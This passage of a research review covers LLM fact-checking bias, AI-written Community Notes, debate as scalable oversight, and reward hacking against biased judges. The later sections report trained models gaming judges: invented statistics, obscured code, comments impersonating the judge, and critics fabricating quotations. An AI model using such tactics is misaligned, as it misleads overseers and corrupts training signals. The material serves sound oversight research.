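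Another explanation is that more of the reliable right-leaning outlets only just met NewsGuard's standard. Loru and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected at least three-quarters of the outlets that a second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, rated as having medium credibility. Models this strict would reject more right-leaning outlets if more of them were borderline, even without a political bias. Comparing outlets with the same detailed score would help to separate the two explanations.

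Much of a model's judgment seems to come from the outlet's name. Loru and colleagues repeated the test but gave the models only the web address. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's only from 0.79 to 0.77. Reputation is a sensible cue for judging a famous newspaper, but it doesn't help with an outlet the model has barely encountered. In Prama and Islam's *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, larger models often declined to rate the country's 20 most popular outlets because they lacked information, while smaller ones were more likely to make things up.

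Evidence of a national slant is mixed. *Do language models favor their home countries?* had four models rate world leaders. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

Models' attitudes towards leaders may affect their judgments of truth. The more favourably GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek rated a leader, the more they agreed with flattering falsehoods about that person. The link was weaker for hostile falsehoods, perhaps because developers train models to avoid attacking people.

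### Chatbots that check posts on X

Users of X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied more than 1.5 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, from February to September 2025. They had professional fact-checkers rate a small sample of the posts and later enlarged the sample. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports the newer figures.

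| Comparison | Posts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and fact-checkers | 100 | 57.7% |
| Grok and fact-checkers | 100 | 54.5% |
| Fact-checkers with each other | 100 | 64.0% |
| Grok 3 and fact-checkers, larger sample | 188 | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers with each other, larger sample | 188 | 59.3% |

In the larger sample, Grok agreed with the professionals almost as often as they agreed with each other. It could still be more biased than they are, because an agreement rate doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones.

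Models agree with fact-checkers more often when researchers leave out the unclear cases. *Request a Note* (2025) compares a GPT model's verdicts with those of the fact-checking site PolitiFact on 1,065 statements, excluding intermediate ratings such as "half true". The model correctly judged 81.6% of the true statements and 80.0% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.74 and a c of −0.03, so it had almost no bias towards either verdict. But even a neutral judge can call many more statements true than really are when nearly all of them are false. Only 49 of these statements were true, while the model called about 243 true, and about five in six of those verdicts were wrong.

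The task is also harder when models must make finer distinctions. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each of more than 6,000 claims. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models did poorly but improved when given selected evidence, which suggests that finding good evidence is a large part of the difficulty.

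Wack and Warren studied a later sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the original posts they analysed, and judged 51.4% of those to be true. This figure can't show whether Grok is biased toward judging posts true, because nobody knows what share of them were true. In a sample of Grok's verdicts, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of the "true" ones and 79.8% of the "false" ones, but the two models could share a bias.

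In the 2025 data, the bots agreed on only 52.6% of posts, but this result is more compatible with Wack and Warren's than it looks. Renault and colleagues found that one bot called a post true and the other called it false on 13.6% of posts, and the remaining disagreements were milder. Wack and Warren's figures cover only posts on which Grok gave a definite verdict and Perplexity could reach a conclusion.

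Fast-moving news and altered images seem especially difficult for model fact-checkers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts in various languages and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok missed some manipulated material during the 2026 war but judged other items correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

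The version of a model that researchers test may also differ from the one people use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots through their developer interfaces and found them repeating false claims about AI-generated images and wars. Google said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims. In Renault and colleagues' first sample, by contrast, Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through its developer interface than as a bot on X.

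### AI-written Community Notes

AI programs now write a large share of Community Notes. Eight bots write half of them, according to the headline of a May 2026 report by the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis, which Li and Bakker cite. In February 2026, X also introduced a system in which Grok drafts notes and human contributors help revise them, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

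Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes written by their AI system with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from X users. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 100 ("helpful"), politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes almost 10 points higher than people's notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher.

The AI notes' better ratings don't necessarily mean they were more accurate. Raters who had reservations about a note were about as likely to call it incorrect whether a person or the AI had written it (22.6% and 24.0%). The AI did better on sourcing and neutral language. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, who cited posts on X much more often. Raters may have been responding partly to credibility cues, including the label that marked the notes as AI-written.

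The AI's notes did worse on one point. Among raters with reservations, 36.6% said the AI's note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7% for people's notes. This often happened when the system took jokes, satire or opinions literally. That is a failure at the first step of fact-checking rather than in weighing evidence.

### When people trust an automated verdict

In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies his truth-default theory to people who use AI and automated fact-checking. He considers fact-checking the best way to find out whether information is true, but says people don't think to do it unless they have a reason to be suspicious. The essay opens with students who used references that AI had invented.

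Someone who asks Grok whether a post is true is already suspicious of it. If Grok's verdicts on these posts are roughly right, that suspicion is often misplaced. Under Levine's theory, the same person would probably accept Grok's answer unless something in it raised a new doubt. The answers often give readers little to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

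In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by models changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trust also depended on general beliefs about machines, such as that algorithms are more objective than people or lack human judgment. These influences can affect a fact-checker's credibility regardless of its accuracy.

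### Why an error rate doesn't identify the cue

None of these audits compared matched pairs of claims that differed only in style or dialect. The posts in DFRLab's audit were in several languages, but they weren't translations of one another. If Grok made more mistakes in Persian than in English, the cause could be the language, the subject, the images or a shortage of reliable reporting.

Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. The models could be biased against Republicans, or the posts may really have been less accurate. Renault and colleagues point out that professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters show the same pattern, which supports the second explanation, though those groups could also share a bias. Isolating the account's effect would require posting the same claim from accounts with different political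 leanings.

Wack and Warren's main sample has 36,675 requests to Grok about 29,294 posts, so some posts drew more than one request. Comparing Grok's answers about the same post would show how much its verdict varies with the time and wording of the request, but not with the wording of the claim.

To test whether a claim's wording affects the verdict, researchers need to run the whole system on a matched pair of claims that differ only in wording, and save the search results for each. If the verdicts differ, swapping the two sets of results would show whether the wording changed what the system found or how it weighed the evidence.

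## Debates judged by weaker models

In a debate, the judge gets its evidence from two opposing models, while a fact-checker has to find its own. The judge is usually weaker than the debaters, and weaker judges tend to be more swayed by answer order and padding, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found.

### The assumption behind debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight in 2018. If two models debate whether a contract permits a refund, one might quote clause 12, which allows refunds within 30 days, and the other might quote clause 30, which excludes sale items. The judge can then settle the question by reading two clauses instead of the whole contract. In a consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, the judge might never hear about clause 30.

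Debate rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*). A false case has to contain at least one flaw, and the opponent needs to expose only one. But this helps only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it as a flaw.

### How a credibility bias could break it

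A judge with a credibility bias might see the flaw and still choose the side that sounds better. A simple model shows when this matters. Let *e* be the average advantage that the evidence gives the true side, and *b* the effect of irrelevant cues such as tone. *b* is negative when those cues favour the false side. Both are measured in standard deviations of the judge's random error. Φ gives the share of the bell curve that lies below a given position, and is the inverse of the function z used earlier.

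> chance that the judge picks the true side = Φ(e + b)

If *e* is 1 and the cues have no effect, the judge is right 84% of the time. If the cues push the judge by 0.5 toward the true side in half of the debates and toward the false side in the other half, accuracy falls only to 81%. If they always push toward the false side, accuracy falls to 69% with a push of 0.5 and to 50%, the same as guessing, with a push of 1.

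A bias therefore does most harm when only the false side can exploit it. If both debaters sound certain, a judge's preference for certainty helps neither. But when the evidence is mixed and only the honest debater admits it, a judge that penalises hedging, as most judges in EMBER did, will tend to favour the other debater.

Voudouris similarly argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that if a human judge's errors are systematic, debaters can steer the argument toward questions the judge tends to get wrong. According to UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, both the institute's outline of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify such errors as a weak point.

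### Hidden and visible evidence

The first well-known successes came from debates in which the judge lacked the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate helped both human and model judges, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further, as the assumption predicts.

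*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller. The models in both studies are long out of date.

The difference suggests that much of the early gain came from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't see. That gain is useful, but it isn't evidence that debate helps a judge resist a misleading argument when the judge already has the relevant facts.

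### When a critic helped

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. They checked the answers against hidden tests or a hidden solution.

In each debate, a proposer wrote an answer, and a critic said whether it agreed. Both then argued for their positions over two rounds, without seeing each other's speech from the same round. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defended the same answer without a critic. Nobody told either model to defend something false, so the consultancy was a harder baseline to beat than the usual one, in which the consultant must argue for a wrong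 answer half the time.

The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones:

> F1 for a class = 2 × (right verdicts of that class) / (all verdicts of that class + all answers that belong to it)
>
> macro-F1 = (F1 for "correct" + F1 for "incorrect") / 2

A judge that accepts every answer can't get a high macro-F1. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, the average of its F1 scores for "correct" (0.82) and "incorrect" (0).

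The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy, in points out of 100, and how often the judges checked the answer by working through the problem themselves. Each range covers two versions of the format, one with the full speeches and one with only the opening positions.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
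| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges. One of these gains fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's prompt, so they describe the gains as ranging from 7 to 16 points. For the other two judges, they could rule out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points, but not smaller ones.

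Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, debate lowered the rate at which the three judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points, and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. When a model defended its answer unopposed, judges became more likely to accept it whether or not it was right, much as the judges in the study by Cai and colleagues did when they saw a plausible explanation.

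The critic's effect depended on whether the judge was too lenient or too strict when it saw only the answer. Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash were too lenient. When they also saw the critic's opening position, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 35.0 and 20.5 percentage points, respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 was too strict, and the critic led it to accept 33.3 points more of the right answers and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. All three judges became more accurate.

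For those three judges, verdicts after the critic's opening position matched verdicts after the full debate 94–99% of the time, so later speeches added almost nothing. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference to Qwen3.5-35B and lowered Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

### Checking claims or summarising testimony

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic has a "usable advantage". One requirement is that the critic be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge was alone. Models found checking easier than solving in all five pairings, so that alone isn't enough for debate to help.

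Second, the judge must check the critic's claims, for example by running a proposed counterexample through the program to see whether it fails. The two judges that gained nothing tended instead to summarise what each side had said and then give a verdict. gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem in 67–82% of the transcripts without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those with one.

This second condition connects debate to credibility bias, because a judge that only compares two accounts has little to go on except how they sound. Yet the two judges' macro-F1 didn't fall when they checked less, since their critics were about as accurate as the judges. A critic that was persuasive and wrong could have done more harm, but none of the critics in the experiment was trying to mislead.

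Each checking rate comes from 51 to 89 transcripts and is uncertain by 10 to 13 percentage points either way, though gpt-oss-20B's fall is much larger than that. The rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show whether the judges had checked before making a mistake.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are enough to support a hypothesis but not to establish a law. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the results can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could explain both the checking and the gain.

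Another test supports the idea that the critic's advantage matters. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. This was because the stronger judge did much better without a critic and had less to learn from one, not because debate had become worse.

### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

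A debater assigned the wrong answer might believe it, in which case it isn't lying and could defend that answer as well as its opponent defends the truth. In 2025, Carro and colleagues therefore measured what debaters believed before the debates began. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 moral and political questions. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its view after the rewording.

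The four models then debated each other on both sides of every question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge (all five models are now out of date). All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, as measured by Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses as in chess.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying convincingly is hard, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. Across the 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and speaking orders, the judge picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average. If the debaters tended to share the judge's opinions, they would win more often when arguing for what they believed, however well they argued. Belief also doesn't seem to have improved the arguments themselves. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that contradicted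 the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. And because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show that debate favours the truth.

The same study found that when debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. Part of this advantage may be fair, since the second speaker could answer the first speaker's opening speech. But speaking order has nothing to do with which side is right, and a developer who used this format would be rewarding debaters for speaking second.

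The debaters also often chose to argue for the judge's side when the prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own. They did this much less often when the prompt didn't describe the judge. A debater that can choose its side may therefore reinforce a judge's mistake. Assigning sides in advance prevents this, because one debater then has to argue against what the judge believes.

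### Judges with strong prior beliefs

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already hold firm views. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each person judged factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, before and after questioning either two debaters or one consultant. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, and could draw on reference sources.

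| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

After debate, people with mainstream views and sceptics were almost equally accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for the sceptics, and the second figure could be due to chance.

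Much of the difference arose because judges who started with the right answer were less likely to abandon it in debates. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and when it contradicted judges who had started with the right answer, only 49.3% of them kept it. Hearing an opponent seems to have made arguments for the wrong answer much less persuasive.

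This setting resembles that of Khan and colleagues because the debaters had sources and the judges didn't. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had no special access to the answers. They were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, debating little-known scientific and technological subjects such as mirror life.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's rise was significant, but that group had started lower. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

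Reading the debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, by far the weakest of the three, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly without the debate, so they had little room to improve, but this doesn't explain why a debate would make a judge less accurate.

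To imitate a judge with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues wrote a false general belief into the judge's prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With a true belief in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, so in both cases the judge moved further toward the belief it started with. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

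These figures may be weak evidence of how models revise real beliefs. The judge was prompted both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. A judge that stuck to the false belief may just have given more weight to the first instruction.

### People who oversee a model they trust

A human overseer often knows a model's answer before checking it, and knows that the model is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how this knowledge affects people's judgment. Both used models that are now obsolete.

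In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They estimated the chance that each of two answers was right, saw GPT-4's answer, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

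*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the version published at a conference the next year, reports that people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence increased less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped a little. But final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, no better than accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

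Many participants wrote in their notes that they trusted the model's answer more when they found nothing against it, which suggests how this happened. This reasoning is sound only if the search would probably have turned up an error if there was one, and a beginner who spends 20 minutes on the law of evidence will miss a lot. The suggestions didn't fix this. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

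The other experiment was closer to a debate. Half of the 192 participants read an argument for each of the two answers before chatting with GPT-3.5 about a question. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They did better than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison.

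People who read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer, but the study found no sign that they had become better at distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. Reading both arguments seems to have made them more sceptical of the model in general, which resembles a change in criterion more than a gain in discriminability. This scepticism helps when the model is wrong but hurts when it is right.

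Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several turns. They point out that consultants in most debate studies argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real model usually gives the answer it thinks is best. They knew of no public test in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than judges working with a leading model that chose its own answer.

### Whether debate corrects the bias or rewards it

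The best evidence that debate can correct a bias comes from Elasky and colleagues' tests on the programming problems. They used two sizes of judge and two prompts, one of which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence. Across the four combinations, macro-F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in consultancy and from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate. The wording of a prompt can shift a judge's bias considerably, but it hardly mattered here when there was a critic, probably because the judge had something specific to check.

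Other evidence suggests that debate can reward a bias. Examples include the second speaker's advantage and the finding, measured with CW-POR, that small judges sometimes chose a forceful falsehood with high confidence. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that debate gives models a reason to be persuasive, which isn't always the same as being honest. When models instead worked together to find exactly where they disagreed, non-expert judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. This procedure differs from debate in several ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion.

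A 2026 study by Carro and colleagues offers weak evidence that a false position can be more persuasive than a true one. After the study's debates, panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussed their verdicts. A lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. The evidence is weak because the pattern reversed in panels of different models, and the prompts may have fixed the false beliefs more firmly than the true ones.

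Both cases can be right, because they apply to different judges and tasks. A judge that can run a program or test a rule on a grid can check who is right, and a critic shows it where to look. On a question about surgery or morality, a weak judge may be unable to check, and must then rely on general plausibility and how the debaters sound. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate could help on less checkable tasks by breaking a vague judgment into smaller claims.

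None of these experiments changed one debater's tone or dialect while keeping its arguments fixed, so they don't measure credibility bias directly. A matched-pair test could take finished debates and make two versions of each, one with only the true side's speeches reworded to sound hesitant and one with only the false side's. The judge's verdicts should barely change between versions if it checks the claims, but should change with the tone if it summarises testimony.

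The debaters in the studies by Elasky, Rahman and Carro were also not trained against their judges. A debater rewarded for winning has many chances to discover which cues a judge favours, although Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that training with debate can reduce reward hacking.

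## Training a model against a biased judge

A debater can exploit a judge's bias only by luck unless it is trained on that judge's scores. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and the training program makes the kinds of answer that scored well more common. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Because the judge's score is the only reward, training reinforces anything that raises it, including features that have nothing to do with being right.

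*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

> judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in the judge's scores average out over many answers, but a bias persists because it favours the same features every time. A model trained against the judge can therefore raise its score by showing those features more often, which is a form of reward hacking.

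### A judge that would train doubt away

The results for GPT-4o in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* are detailed enough to work out what a model would learn from that judge. Suppose a model earns 1 point for each answer GPT-4o accepts and nothing for the rest, and has a probability *p* of being right. In each formula below, the first number is the share of GPT-4's right answers that GPT-4o accepted, and the second is the share of its wrong ones:

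> average reward for a plain answer = 0.927 × p + 0.179 × (1 − p)
>
> average reward for a hedged answer = 0.737 × p + 0.114 × (1 − p)

| Chance of being right | Plain | Hedged | Cost of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.329 | 0.239 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 0.628 | 0.488 | 0.140 |
| 100% | 0.927 | 0.737 | 0.190 |

Hedging lowers a model's expected score by 0.065 + 0.125 × p, which is positive at every probability p. Even a model whose answer is certain to be wrong scores higher if it sounds sure, so training against this judge would teach the model not to hedge.

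This calculation is an illustration, not a result observed in a training run. GPT-4o also had a reference answer, which judges used in training often lack. Without one, the penalty for hedging could be larger or smaller.

A model trained on the verdicts of GPT-4-turbo, the one judge that slightly favoured hedged answers, would instead learn to hedge everything. Neither judge would train a model to hedge only when it is unsure. That requires hedged answers to get a higher reward than unhedged ones when *p* is low and a lower reward when *p* is high. A perfectly accurate judge that ignored hedges wouldn't work either, since it would reward both kinds of answer equally. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites a related finding that grading schemes encourage guessing if they give no credit for declining to answer.

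### How a small gap grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a gap changes a model's behaviour. They studied sycophancy, but their main theorem covers any trait of an answer. Training usually balances reward against staying close to the original model, and the ideal solution to that trade-off has a simple form:

> new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

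Here β is the strength of the training pressure. Suppose the model in the example above has a 60% chance of being right and starts by hedging half of its answers. If each plain answer earned exactly 0.628 and each hedged one 0.488, the share of hedged answers would fall to 46.5% with a β of 1, 19.8% with a β of 10, and 1.5% with a β of 30, with no change in the judge's preference. A judge with a tenth of GPT-4o's penalty would have the same effect under ten times the pressure, so the much smaller penalties in judges from 2026 may still matter in long training runs.

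Under weak training pressure, a trait becomes more common if answers that have it earn higher rewards on average. When the pressure is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average and even reverse the direction of the change. Training also has little to amplify if the model almost never shows the trait at the start.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a model trained against a judge built to accept any answer without a box around it. The model began exploiting the flaw at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. In another check, a model that the researchers hadn't primed with exploitable answers produced only 5 of them in 76,800 samples and never learned the exploit.

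Shapira and colleagues also tested their prediction on real reward models. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers received a higher reward on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers were rewarded more on average and fell on the others.

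The smallest model in the lie-detector study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B, picked up a credibility cue during training. It came to open nearly every reply with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must disclose". Many of these replies were truthful, but the opening seems to have earned high rewards whatever came after it.

### Confidence and persuasion in 2024

Two older studies tested parts of this process on models that are now obsolete. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models pairs of identical answers, one with a random confidence score of 0–3 out of 10 and the other with a score of 7–10. The reward models consistently preferred the answer with the higher score, even when people had rejected that answer. Chatbots trained with human feedback also stated high confidence more often than the same models did before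 that training.

This is the closest observed counterpart to the hedging example. However, more confidence didn't always mean worse calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy). Llama 3 8B's calibration improved after ordinary training in 9 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy rose in all nine, so the model's high confidence had probably become better justified.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judgment. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

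| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Passages, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards had probably caused the misleading outputs.

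Only some of this is credibility bias. The passage model learned to invent authoritative-sounding statistics, which are a misleading cue. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried, so raters who couldn't find a bug had little evidence that one existed.

Model judges are vulnerable too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics using judges that had no reference answers. According to the summary in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the judges passed more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers.

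### Training with and without a critic

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of whether a critic can prevent this. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might surpass the older one supervising it.

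In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided eight times whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, a critic read the solution and wrote an objection before the judge decided. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. The same model learned both roles. A third version rewarded the solver according to an answer key, to estimate how much the model could have learned from a reliable reward.

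| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also agreed less and less with the answer key. With a critic, agreement lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. That gap was small, though, and the estimate is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the researchers treated several answers to the same problem as independent and ran the answer-key version only once. The steadier accuracy is probably more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

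The solver trained without a critic relied heavily on credibility cues. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments impersonating the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

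Persuasion skills also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills did. When the answer key supplied the reward, the model received much more reward on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. When the judge supplied it, the gap was far smaller. Google DeepMind suggests that a judge's errors may be similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A credibility bias would fit that description, since a model can use a confident tone with any answer.

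The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster than the one that saw a single solution.

Another test used a weaker judge, with its reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this judge sooner, which matches the trend within model families in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic.

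### Limiting the critic's words

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. According to a Google DeepMind post about the work, the accuracy of the solutions then collapsed. When the critic can defeat any solution, the solver gains nothing by finding the right one.

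The researchers penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits kept training stable and produced similar peak accuracy. However, they may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error. A wrong assumption in the middle of a long proof can take more than 150 words to expose, and the judge may miss it if the critic can only point to it.

The limits also didn't make the critic honest. It found real gaps in solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, and under the 150-word limit it began using bold type and more emphatic language. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic without that instruction.

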